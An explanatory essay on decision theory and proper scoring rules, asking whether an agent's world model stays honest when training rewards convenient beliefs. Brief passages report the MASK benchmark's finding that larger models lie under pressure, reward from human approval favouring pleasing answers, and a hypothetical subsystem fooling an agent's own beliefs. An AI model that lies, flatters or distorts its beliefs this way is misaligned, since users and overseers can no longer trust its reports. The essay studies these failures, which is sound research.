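# Can a goal-directed agent keep its world model honest under optimization pressure?

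## What an honest world model is

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. To choose well, it needs a world model, which represents how things are and what each action would bring about. The model helps only to the extent that it is accurate, but the agent's goals, and the training that shaped the agent to reach them, can push the model toward beliefs that are rewarded and away from beliefs that the evidence supports. In people, this is called wishful thinking. For AI developers, it is a design problem, because they build systems by rewarding results but want those systems to represent the world accurately, including the facts that make the results look bad.

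For example, a small firm might use a program to plan its deliveries. For each order, the program selects whether the firm promises the customer delivery within 30 or 60 minutes. A van can arrive within 30 minutes if the roads are clear, but not if they are jammed. The firm gains if it keeps a 30-minute promise and loses if it breaks one.

### Credences and utilities

Decision theorists describe such an agent with two sets of numbers. Its credences are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, where 1 is certainty that something is so and 0 is certainty that it is not. Its utilities measure how much it wants each outcome. In Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, credences capture how an agent takes the world to be, and utilities how it would like the world to be. Suppose the planner's numbers are these:

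| | Roads clear (credence 0.6) | Roads jammed (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Promise 30 minutes | +10 | −20 |
| Promise 60 minutes | +2 | +2 |

The standard recipe multiplies the utility of each outcome by the credence in the state that leads to it, and adds up the products. The sum is the expected utility of the act, and a rational agent picks the act with the highest one:

$$EU(A) = \sum_i Cr(S_i)\cdot U(O_i)$$

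The short promise has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. The long promise yields +2 whatever the traffic, so the planner promises 60 minutes.

If the planner's credence in clear roads rises to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the expected value of the short promise becomes 9 − 2 = 7. The planner switches to the short promise once its credence passes about 0.73. If the roads are in fact clear on six days in ten, the firm still averages −2 per short promise, while the planner expects 7.

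A change in the utilities could have produced the same switch. If the credence stays at 0.6 but the penalty for a late van falls from 20 to 9, the short promise has an expected utility of 6 − 3.6 = 2.4, which again beats the long one. An observer who sees only the promises cannot tell whether the planner is too optimistic about traffic or gives little weight to lateness. This is one reason a world model's honesty is hard to check from the outside.

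Nothing in the recipe protects the 0.6. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to ends, takes the credences as given. The encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* describes the standard approach as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which beliefs are reasonable. Schwarz also treats "what should you believe?" and "how should you act, given your beliefs?" as separate questions. A textbook can sensibly separate them this way, but whoever builds and trains a machine has to bring about that separation in it.

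### Honesty, accuracy and honest reports

A world model is honest if its credences depend on evidence and prior assumptions, not on the consequences of holding or reporting them. A belief is convenient if an agent favors it because holding it serves a goal, whether or not it is true. The planner's credence of 0.9 is convenient if the firm pays a bonus for short promises and the planner's credence is 0.9 because of that bonus.

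We can test a model against this definition by doubling the bonus while holding the traffic data fixed. An honest model's credence in clear roads should not change, unless the bonus is itself evidence about the roads. For example, the firm might pay more for short promises in weeks when it knows that the roadworks are over. An honest planner that has noticed this pattern will rightly become more confident that the roads are clear when the bonus rises.

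Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a similar definition in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* for the Scientist AI, their proposed system for answering questions without pursuing goals. By "honest" they mean "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". The prior, the type of model and the data determine the system's outputs, with no influence from a utility function over the effects of its answers. They add that an honest predictor can still be wrong because of a bad prior, too little data or too little computing power.

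Of the three terms in the definition, "non-strategic" is the one that separates honest models from dishonest ones. "Calibrated" fits a little awkwardly beside it, because calibration describes how forecasts turn out rather than how they were produced. A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability turn out true. A planner that learned about traffic in another city may be non-strategic and still be badly calibrated in this one. A calibrated planner can also be uninformative. If the roads are clear on 60% of days, a planner that gives a 0.6 probability of clear roads every morning, without looking at any cameras, is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless.

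A world model can be inaccurate without being dishonest, and the pattern of its errors distinguishes the two cases. If a planner only lacks data, the gaps in that data explain its mistakes. If optimization pressure has distorted its model, the planner tends to predict that roads are clear when they aren't, and its errors grow with the size of the bonus.

An honest report is a statement that matches the speaker's world model. A system can have an excellent model and still make dishonest reports, as when the planner puts the chance of a jam at 40% and tells the customer that delays are out of the question. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define honesty and truthfulness using two causal models, one of the real environment and one of the environment as the agent represents it. An answer is truthful if it is correct in the real environment.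 It is honest if it names the value that is most probable in the agent's own model, given what the agent observes. In their example, an AI weather reporter's wind gauge gets stuck and from then on shows "no wind". A capable reporter that knows about the fault relies on its other instruments and on how often the wind blows. A reporter that doesn't know about the fault will say "no wind" in a gale, which is honest but not truthful. They argue that truthfulness may be too much to require of an agent with limited knowledge, but that honesty is always attainable. The two coincide for an agent with enough information and capability.

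Under this definition, a report is honest if it matches the agent's own model, whatever shaped that model, so an agent can honestly report a belief it holds because the belief is convenient. Suppose a planner's probability that the roads are clear has drifted to 0.9 because optimism is rewarded. It still meets the definition when it tells customers the roads are probably clear. The definition cannot distinguish 0.9 from 0.6, because "clear" is the more probable value in both cases.

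Experiments on language models have the same limit. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested honesty in *The MASK Benchmark* with 1,500 cases in which a model has some reason to state a falsehood, such as an instruction to write a flattering press statement. They asked each model about the fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. Then they applied the pressure and compared the model's statement with that belief. They counted a statement that contradicted the belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicted the facts as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

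Those models date from early 2025 or before, and the best-known of them lied in 27% to 63% of cases. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard for the test, honesty scores now range from about 42% to 96%, although evasive answers count as honest there. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's rerun with seven newer models, reports that most of them still follow the old trend and that two are far more honest than it predicts. These differences in what models say under pressure are real, but if training has distorted a belief and the model also gives the distorted answer to the neutral questions, its statement matches its belief and the test records no lie. The test counts the error under accuracy, together with errors from ignorance.

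Anthropic asks for both kinds of honesty in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It describes honesty as partly a matter of tracking the truth and "refusing to deceive yourself, in addition to not deceiving others". Most work on measuring honesty in AI concerns the deception of others, probably because it is easier to compare a statement with a belief than a belief with the evidence behind it.

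### Optimization pressure and how training works

Optimization pressure is any process of choice, training or selection that keeps what scores higher on some objective. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes optimization in similar terms, as computational work to find something that scores highly. The process need not involve anyone's wishes. Suppose the firm tries ten planners whose traffic estimates are off by random amounts, and keeps the one that brings in the most orders. Short promised times bring in orders, so the planner it keeps is likely to overrate the chance of clear roads.

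Training does something similar in small steps. Most current AI systems are neural networks, layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that training adjusts these strengths, called weights, when the model makes mistakes. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs. The gradient gives the direction to turn each knob by listing, for every weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight went up a tiny bit. The training program computes the gradient, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats.

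The source of the error matters here. In self-supervised prediction, the model sees part of the data and predicts the rest, such as the next word of a text or the afternoon's traffic from the morning's. The data contain the answer, so nobody has to grade the prediction. In reinforcement learning, the developers score what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs, or from people who say which answers they prefer.

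A planner with a single weight *w*, its credence that the roads are clear, can illustrate what each does to a belief. In self-supervised prediction, the error is the squared gap between *w* and the outcome (1 for clear, 0 for jammed). This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true credence. The gradient is 2(*w* − 1) on a clear day and 2*w* on a jammed one, or −0.8 and +1.2 at *w* = 0.6. Training moves *w* against the gradient, so clear days push it up and jammed days push it down. If six days in ten are clear, the pushes cancel at *w* = 0.6, since 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0, and the weight settles near the true frequency.

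Suppose we now train the same weight by reward. The planner makes the short promise with probability *w*, and the firm scores each order as it comes in, giving +10 for a short promise and +2 for a long one, with no deduction for late vans. The average reward is 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w*. This rises with *w* regardless of traffic, so training drives *w* to 1.

Even a perfect reward doesn't guarantee an honest model, because the reward is based only on the promise, not on whether the credence is accurate. If we correct the careless score to include late vans, using the firm's true utilities from the table, the average reward becomes −2*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 − 4*w*, and training drives *w* to 0. The planner then makes the right promise every time, but its "credence" in clear roads is zero in a town where they are clear on most days.

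The toy example forces its result by using one weight as both a belief and a rule for acting. Real networks have room to keep the two separate, but their weights are also updated by gradients. A gradient from reward has the same form as one from prediction error. Each is a number for every weight, with no record of its source.

### Three routes from goals to beliefs

Training by reward is thus one way goals influence beliefs, even in systems that have no intention of fooling themselves or anyone else. Bengio and colleagues see this in the common practice of training language models on human approval, which rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them. Training reinforces answers that please the judge, along with whatever in the network produced them.

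An agent might also adopt a belief deliberately, for the sake of its effects. Schwarz uses Pascal's wager as an exercise. If God exists, a pious life brings salvation and an impious one damnation, so piety has the higher expected utility even at a low credence that God exists. This argument concerns how to live, but replacing "live piously" with "believe that God exists" makes the same calculation recommend a belief for its payoff, without any new evidence. By its present credence of 0.6, the delivery planner expects to lose 2 on each short promise, so talking itself into a credence of 0.9 looks like a bad move. The higher credence would have to help in some way other than through the decisions it informs, for instance because the firm scraps planners that sound doubtful.

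The remaining route is through the planner's effects on the world. A decision table like the planner's is sound only if the choice of act does not affect which state occurs. Schwarz gives the example of a student whose table has the columns "will pass" and "won't pass". The student notices that not studying is more fun in both cases and concludes that there is no point in studying. The planner breaks the same rule once the firm is large enough. If it forecasts clear roads and makes a few hundred short promises, the promises send a few hundred vans onto the ring road, which helps make the forecast false. There are also forecasts that help bring about what they predict.

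An agent's actions can change the evidence it sees as well as the facts. A planner that sends its vans only down roads it already expects to be clear will seldom learn about the others. Demski and Garrabrant describe a more extreme case, using a design they call not particularly realistic. One part of the agent seeks accurate beliefs and another seeks results. If the results-seeking part grows too capable, it may try to fool the other. Such an agent can update its credences correctly on the evidence it receives, and its world model can be honest by the definition above, even though its goals have determined what that evidence is.

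## How scoring rules reward accurate beliefs

A scoring rule is a function that takes a probability forecast and the outcome and returns a grade. One example is the squared gap between credence and outcome, which held the delivery planner's credence at the true frequency of clear roads. Meteorologists first used such rules to grade weather forecasts. Glenn Brier proposed the squared gap in 1950, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. In 1956, the computer scientist John McCarthy clearly stated what such a rule must achieve. In a letter summing up that work, McCarthy (1981) described the task as paying a weatherman so that he reveals his actual subjective probabilities.

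A proper rule gives the best expected score for reporting the true credence, provided that the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. A strictly proper rule gives every other report a worse expected score. For a yes-or-no question, let *c* be the forecaster's credence, *r* its report and *y* the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The two best-known strictly proper rules are the Brier penalty and the logarithmic penalty:

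$$\text{Brier: } (r-y)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Logarithmic: } -\ln r \text{ if } y=1,\quad -\ln(1-r) \text{ if } y=0$$

The logarithmic penalty depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is the same as the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train language models to predict text, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

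Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.7 in rain. If it reports *r*, its expected Brier penalty is 0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*². The table compares four possible reports under the Brier rule, the logarithmic rule and a rule that penalizes the absolute error |*r* − *y*|.

| Report | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
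| 0.7 | **0.21** | **0.61** | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | **0.30** |

Absolute error looks like a perfectly reasonable way to grade a forecast, but it rewards a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 for claiming certainty. Raising the report from 0.7 to 0.8 saves 0.1 if it rains and costs 0.1 if it doesn't. Since rain is more likely, the move pays, and so does every further step up to 1. Under the Brier rule, each step up saves a little less than the one before and risks a little more, and the two balance at 0.7. The expected Brier penalty can also be written as

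$$c(1-c) + (r-c)^2$$

The first term comes from the forecaster's own uncertainty, which it cannot reduce by changing its report. The second is the cost of misreporting.

Some rules are proper without being strictly proper. One gives a point whenever the outcome the forecaster called most probable occurs. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain then loses nothing by reporting 0.99, so the rule reveals only which side of 0.5 the credence is on. Adjusting a proper rule can also make it improper. Meteorologists often convert scores into "skill scores", which measure improvement over a reference forecast such as the historical average. These are generally improper even when the original rule is proper, according to Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005).

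All strictly proper scoring rules rank the true probability first, but they can rank other forecasts differently, even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. Suppose it snows on one day in ten, and one forecaster always gives snow a 1% probability while another always gives it 20%. Under the Brier rule, the 1% forecaster has a slightly lower average penalty (0.098 against 0.100). Under the logarithmic rule, the 20% forecaster has a much lower one (0.36 against 0.47), because that rule heavily penalizes a 1% forecast when it snows. When a developer selects among imperfect predictors, the choice of rule therefore determines which kinds of error remain.

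### Why proper rules come from convex curves

There are infinitely many proper rules, and a single theorem describes them. McCarthy found a version in 1956, Leonard Savage gave another in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved it in a general and rigorous form. It is easier to picture with rewards than with penalties, so let *S* be a score that the forecaster wants to be high. Leaving aside some technical conditions, a rule for a yes-or-no question is proper exactly when there is a convex function *G*, one whose graph never bends downward, such that

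$$S(r,1) = G(r) + (1-r)\,G'(r), \qquad S(r,0) = G(r) - r\,G'(r)$$

Here *G*′(*r*) is the slope of the curve at *r*. The rule is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches. If we weight the two scores by *c* and 1 − *c*, the expected score is *G*(*r*) + (*c* − *r*)*G*′(*r*), which is the height at *c* of the tangent line to the curve at *r*.

Each report *p* picks out the line tangent to a convex curve *G* at *p*. The line's height at the right edge of the graph is the score if the event happens, and its height at the left edge is the score if it doesn't. A forecaster with credence *c* expects a score equal to the line's height at *c*, so she wants the line that is highest there. That line is the tangent at *c*, because a convex curve lies above its tangents except where they touch it. For the Brier rule, *G*(*p*) = *p*² − *p*, which is 0 at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. The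 tangent at 0.7 runs from −0.49 to −0.09 and has a height of −0.21 at 0.7, while the tangent at 1 runs from −1 to 0 and has a height of −0.30 at 0.7.

The theorem also holds in the other direction. Under any scoring rule, a fixed report has two possible scores, so its expected score plotted against the credence is a straight line. A forecaster's best expected score at each credence is on the highest of these lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex. With absolute error, the lines for the reports 0 and 1 form that whole edge, which is a V with its corner at 0.5. The lines for all other reports touch the V only at the corner, so anyone whose credence isn't exactly 0.5 does best by reporting 0 or 1.

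The more sharply the curve bends at a point, the more expected score an agent loses by misreporting there. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, while the logarithmic curve bends more and more sharply toward 0 and 1. A result by Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery discuss, connects this to decisions. In effect, a proper rule averages over many two-option choices, each with a threshold credence at which the better option changes. The curve's bend at a threshold is the weight given to that choice. The delivery planner faces only one such choice, with a threshold of about 0.73. If its developers grade it only on its promises, every credence below 0.73 does equally well on a route where the true chance of clear roads is 0.6. This is why training on a perfect reward could push the planner's credence to 0 while it made the right promise every time. The Brier rule weights all thresholds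 equally, so the credence has to be right even for decisions the planner will never face.

### The accuracy argument for coherent credences

A scoring rule grades the probabilities a forecaster reports, which may differ from what the forecaster believes. Philosophers have applied the same functions to credences themselves, to explain why a rational person's credences should obey the laws of probability, such as the law that the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. They call credences that obey these laws coherent. An older defense of coherence, the Dutch book argument, shows that people with incoherent credences will accept sets of bets that are certain to lose them money. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), James Joyce objects that this is only a prudential reason, and that a flaw in someone's beliefs should show up in how well they fit the facts.

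Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. If it rains, the Brier penalties add up to (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the sum is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. The incoherent credences are thus less accurate whether or not it rains, and we can know this without checking the weather. In decision theory terms, the coherent pair dominates the incoherent pair.

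If we plot the credence in rain against the credence in no rain, the two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the line segment between them. The Brier penalty is the squared distance to whichever point is true. The perpendicular from (0.6, 0.6) meets the segment at (0.5, 0.5), which is closer to both ends and so gets a lower penalty whether or not it rains. Joyce's example, (0.6, 0.2), moves to (0.7, 0.3) in the same way. Bruno de Finetti proved that, under squared penalties, any incoherent set of credences can be improved like this.

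Joyce needs two premises to turn this mathematics into a requirement of rationality. The first is that credences should be judged by their accuracy, on a measure that meets certain conditions. The second is that it is irrational to hold credences that some alternative dominates, meaning that the alternative is more accurate in every possible situation, provided that nothing dominates the alternative. The modern theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) states it, is that on any continuous and strictly proper measure, every incoherent set of credences is dominated by some coherent set, and nothing dominates a coherent set.

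Joyce relies on dominance, which compares credences case by case without using probabilities, rather than on expected accuracy, because an expectation makes sense only for someone whose credences are already coherent. Suppose someone gives each of three exclusive possibilities a credence of 1/3 but gives "the second or the third" a credence of 3/4. The credence in the first possibility with the highest expected accuracy is 1/3 if we calculate with the three possibilities separately, but 4/13 if we lump the second and third together.

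The choice of measure is harder to justify. With absolute error, (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) both have a total error of 1 in either weather, so the argument fails in its own example. In 1998, Joyce tried to rule out such measures with a list of axioms. Patrick Maher replied in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of the axioms are implausible, that the argument fails without them, and that one of Joyce's supporting arguments is invalid. In 2009, Joyce argued directly that the measure must be strictly proper. He claimed that for any coherent set of credences, there is some body of evidence to which it is the only rational response. If the measure were not strictly proper, someone with certain coherent credences would expect an alternative to do at least as well and could rationally switch to it, so the original credences would not be the only rational response. According to the Stanford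 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Hájek criticizes this argument and Richard Pettigrew defends it. Someone who doubts that credences must be coherent has little reason to grant the premise about evidence, which seems to assume much of what they question.

Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out very little wishful thinking. A planner with credence 0.9 that the roads are clear and 0.1 that they are jammed is coherent, so no other credences dominate its own. This holds even if a bonus raised its credence in clear roads to 0.9 when the traffic data support 0.6.

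### The accuracy argument for Bayesian updating

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace extended the approach in 2006 to how credences should change. Bayes' rule, which philosophers call conditionalization, requires an agent that learns some evidence *E* to set its new credence in a claim *X* to the share of its old credence in *E* that went to *X* and *E* together:

$$Cr_{new}(X) = \frac{Cr(X \text{ and } E)}{Cr(E)}$$

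Greaves and Wallace prove that an agent with coherent credences expects updating by Bayes' rule to be the most accurate way to respond to new evidence. Suppose the planner can check a traffic light on a map, which is green for clear roads and red for jams. Out of 100 mornings, it expects 50 with clear roads and a green light, 10 with jams and a green light, 10 with clear roads and a red light, and 30 with jams and a red light. Before it looks, its credence in clear roads is 0.6. Under Bayes' rule, that credence rises to 50/60, or about 0.83, if the light is green and falls to 10/40, or 0.25, if the light is red.

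A planner that ignored the light would expect a Brier penalty of 0.24. If it plans to follow Bayes' rule, it expects about 0.16. If it plans to accept good news and ignore bad news, moving to 0.83 on green but staying at 0.6 on red, it expects about 0.21 by its own present credences. Bayes' rule does better because a strictly proper measure favors the planner's conditional credence for each light color. Given a red light, that credence in clear roads is 0.25, and any other credence has a worse expected score.

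This comes closer than the dominance argument to a case against convenient beliefs, because it implies that an agent seeking accuracy should not plan to respond selectively to evidence. But it has stronger premises. It assumes that the agent is already coherent, that the measure is strictly proper, and that rationality requires maximizing expected accuracy. The result also holds for any coherent starting point, so a planner that starts with 0.99 credence in clear roads because optimism once helped it can follow Bayes' rule exactly and stay too optimistic for a long time.

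### Objections to accuracy as the only epistemic good

Both arguments start from the value of accuracy and derive what people ought to believe, an order of explanation that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* summarizes as the epistemic good coming before the epistemic right. One objection is that beliefs should also fit the evidence, which Pettigrew's *Accuracy and Evidence* (2013) treats as an apparent second goal alongside accuracy. Someone who is certain that a fair coin will land heads gets a perfect score whenever it does, while someone with a credence of 0.5 always receives a penalty of 0.25. Defenders of accuracy can reply that certainty has the higher expected penalty, 0.5 against 0.25, but this calculation uses the credence of 0.5. By the certain person's own credences, certainty has an expected penalty of zero. Under a proper measure, anyone with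 coherent credences expects their own to score best, even if those credences are wishful, so something else has to tie credences to the evidence. One option Pettigrew considers is to treat the evidence as a side constraint, which limits the credences an agent may choose from in pursuing accuracy.

Graham Oddie objects that the usual measures of accuracy don't account for how close a false belief is to the truth. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the flag of Suriname has one star. One person is sure that it has two, and another splits their credence equally between two and three. The first person seems nearer the truth because two is closer to one, but their Brier penalty is 2, while the other person's is only 1.5. The ranked probability score, which forecasters use, instead adds the squared errors for "at most one star" and "at most two stars". This gives the first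 person a penalty of 1 and the second 1.25. The score is still strictly proper, but Oddie argues that measures that get such cases right misjudge closeness to the truth in other cases.

Ben Levinstein raises an objection that matters more for anyone who builds a predictor. The importance of being right can depend on the outcome, and a measure that takes account of this is no longer strictly proper. Suppose the delivery firm triples the Brier penalty on jammed days, because errors cost it more then. A planner with a credence of 0.6 in clear roads minimizes its expected penalty, 0.6(1 − *r*)² + 0.4 × 3*r*², by reporting *r* = 1/3. The firm only wanted to express which errors matter most, but it has given the planner a reason to understate its credence in clear roads. The firm can avoid this by instead choosing a convex curve that bends more sharply over the range of credences where mistakes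 are expensive. Gneiting and Raftery note that curves which treat the two outcomes unequally still produce strictly proper rules.

### The assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the outcome

McCarthy's 1956 paper assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the predicted event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote this assumption in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* and observe that most later work on scoring rules also makes it. The assumption keeps *c* fixed in the algebra while the forecaster compares reports. If a traffic forecast could change the chance of a jam, the term *c*(1 − *c*) would also depend on the report, and the forecaster could lower its expected penalty by making the traffic easier to predict.

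The same assumption is present in the argument for Bayesian updating, where it is less visible. If *A*(*Cr*′, *w*) is the accuracy of the credences *Cr*′ in a possible world *w*, the argument uses

$$\text{Expected accuracy of } Cr' = \sum_w Cr(w)\cdot A(Cr', w)$$

The weights *Cr*(*w*) are the same whichever credences the agent adopts. By contrast, as Carr points out in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, expected utility in ordinary decision theory accounts for what an act would bring about. If we calculate expected accuracy that way, the argument no longer holds when a belief affects its own truth.

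McCarthy also wanted the weatherman to gather the evidence that the client would gather. A strictly proper rule rewards better evidence, but not necessarily by as much as the evidence is worth to the client. McCarthy summarizes the solution as amounting to selling the weatherman the client's business and adding a fair side bet on the weather. This contract is harmless for weather, which nobody controls, but it would give a traffic forecaster with its own vans a stake in outcomes it can influence.

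All of these results describe an agent that cares only about its score. De Finetti and Savage could assume this because they imagined a miser playing for money. Joyce instead has to assume that a rational believer wants accuracy for its own sake. The theorems establish what such an agent would believe, but they don't show that an agent with other goals will come to want accuracy. Suppose the planner's reward is *k* times its negative Brier penalty, plus a bonus of *b* × *r* for optimistic forecasts, where *r* is its report. If its credence is *c*, its best report is *c* + *b*/(2*k*), as long as this doesn't exceed 1. With a credence of 0.6, a *k* of 1 and a *b* of 0.2, it reports 0.7. A larger *k* reduces the distortion, but no finite *k* removes it. If training applies the same reward directly to the credence, as it did with the planner's single weight, the credence itself moves to 0.7.

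## When an agent's goals favor true beliefs and when they favor convenient ones

An agent that doesn't value accuracy for its own sake may still need accurate beliefs because it acts on them. The best-known version of this argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that an agent that maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it decides. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another early version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

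### Why free evidence is worth having

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure payoff of 0.5 and a bet that pays 1 if some state holds and nothing otherwise. It thinks the state has a 0.4 probability, so it takes the sure 0.5. Now it gets a free signal that is right 80% of the time. It expects a positive signal with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and Bayes' rule determines what it should believe after each result.

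| Signal | Probability | New credence in the state | Better choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.44 | 0.73 | Bet | 0.73 |
| Negative | 0.56 | 0.14 | Sure 0.5 | 0.50 |

The average over the two rows is 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60, so the signal is worth 0.10 to the agent.

The general proof is short. Let *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on be the possible results of looking. The present expected utility of any act is the average of its expected utilities after each result, weighted by how likely the results are. Let *A*\* be the act that looks best now. An agent that looks first can still choose *A*\* whatever it finds, or switch when something else is better, so

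$$\sum_k Cr(E_k)\,\max_A EU(A \mid E_k)\;\ge\;\sum_k Cr(E_k)\,EU(A^* \mid E_k)\;=\;EU(A^*)$$

The left side is larger only if some possible result would change the agent's choice. A signal that is right just 55% of the time could raise the agent's credence to at most 0.45. The agent would still take the sure 0.5, so the signal is worth nothing to it.

The proof assumes that looking is free, leaves the state unchanged and affects the agent's welfare only through the agent's decision. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" and reexamines the proof's assumptions. The assumption about welfare easily fails. For example, the last page of a detective novel is free evidence about the murderer, but reading it first would spoil the story for most readers. The proof also needs precise credences. If an agent's credence is a range, such as 0.3 to 0.5, the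 theorem no longer holds under the plausible decision theories that *Can free evidence be bad?* considers. Certainty about the evidence matters less, because Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to agents that update on uncertain information.

A bigger limitation, at least for keeping a world model honest, is that the agent calculates the value of evidence with its current credences. Suppose the state holds four times in ten but the agent's credence in it is 0.99. A negative signal would lower that credence only to 0.96, so the agent would bet regardless of the signal and calculates that the signal is worthless. The agent averages 0.40 per round when it could average 0.60. A badly overconfident agent may therefore see no value in the evidence that would correct it.

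### What an agent needs to be accurate about

Good's theorem concerns a decision the agent already faces, but agents often form beliefs before they know how they will use them. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) uses Schervish's result connecting scoring rules to decisions to work out how much an inaccurate credence harms the agent in that situation.

Suppose an agent will have the chance to buy a bet that pays 1 if *X* is true. It doesn't yet know the price *q*, and every price between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With a credence of *x*, it will buy whenever *q* is below *x*. If *X* is true, the agent misses a profit of 1 − *q* at every price above *x*. If *X* is false, it loses *q* at every price below *x*. Its average losses in the two cases are

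$$\int_x^1 (1-q)\,dq = \frac{(1-x)^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \int_0^x q\,dq = \frac{x^2}{2}$$

These are half the Brier penalties for a credence of *x*. The agent wants only money, but it ranks credences the same way as a forecaster graded by the Brier rule. If *X* is true with frequency *p*, an agent with credence *x* loses (*x* − *p*)²/2 more per bet, on average, than an agent with credence *p*. A credence of 0.9 in something that happens six times in ten therefore costs an extra 0.045 per bet. Joyce had to assume that a rational believer wants accuracy for its own sake, but here the agent wants accuracy because of its other goals, provided that it doesn't know which bets it will face.

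If the agent expects the prices that matter most to be near 0 or 1, its losses are closer to the logarithmic penalty. In Levinstein's example of fire insurance, a credence of 0.01 that your house will burn down this year leads to very different purchases from a credence of 0.0001. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million hardly matters in practice, so even the logarithmic penalty isn't quite right for this belief.

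The rule is strictly proper only if the agent thinks it could face any price between 0 and 1. If the agent is certain that no price will fall between 0.2 and 0.4, a credence of 0.25 serves it as well as one of 0.35. The same reasoning applies to whole subjects. Levinstein observes that people are much more likely to act on beliefs about rain than on beliefs about whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand. So an agent with few goals has reason to be accurate about few things.

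Goals also affect which evidence is worth collecting. In another of Levinstein's examples, Alice has a credence of 0.5 that her favorite team won. She can look up who was pitching, which would move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25. Or she can try a source that has a 20% chance of revealing the result and otherwise tells her nothing. Under the Brier rule, the pitcher's name is more useful, because it leaves her with an expected penalty of 0.1875 rather than 0.2. Under the logarithmic rule, the other source is slightly better, with an expected penalty of 0.55 rather than 0.56. Two fans who expect to face different bets will thus learn different things, so their world models can have gaps that match their interests even though neither has distorted a credence.

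### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for agents with many goals. An agent that is good at a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment. Here, a world model is a set of transition probabilities, which give the chance that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

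The theorem has conditions on both the environment and the agent. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities stay fixed over time. The agent takes instructions, each of which is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals or a choice between such sequences. On every instruction, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe its choices under different instructions can then estimate each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

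$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a van on the ring road arrives on time with probability 0.6. The firm tells an agent to send the van out 100 times and to aim either for at most *k* punctual arrivals or for more than *k*. The agent's first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent aims for more than *k* if *k* is 30 and for at most *k* if *k* is 80. The best possible agent switches at *k* = 60, so the firm can infer the 0.6 from the agent's choices without asking for a probability. An agent with δ = 0.1 may switch at a slightly different point, and longer instructions give a better estimate. For *P* = 0.6, the bound allows an error of 0.23 at *n* = 11, 0.07 at *n* = 101 and 0.02 at *n* = 1,001.

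An observer who sees only the delivery planner's promises can't tell whether it is optimistic about traffic or indifferent to lateness. The theorem avoids this problem because the observer chooses the goal and can vary it. A distorted probability that produces the right choice under one goal will produce the wrong choice under another, so an agent that does well under all of them can't distort its probabilities much.

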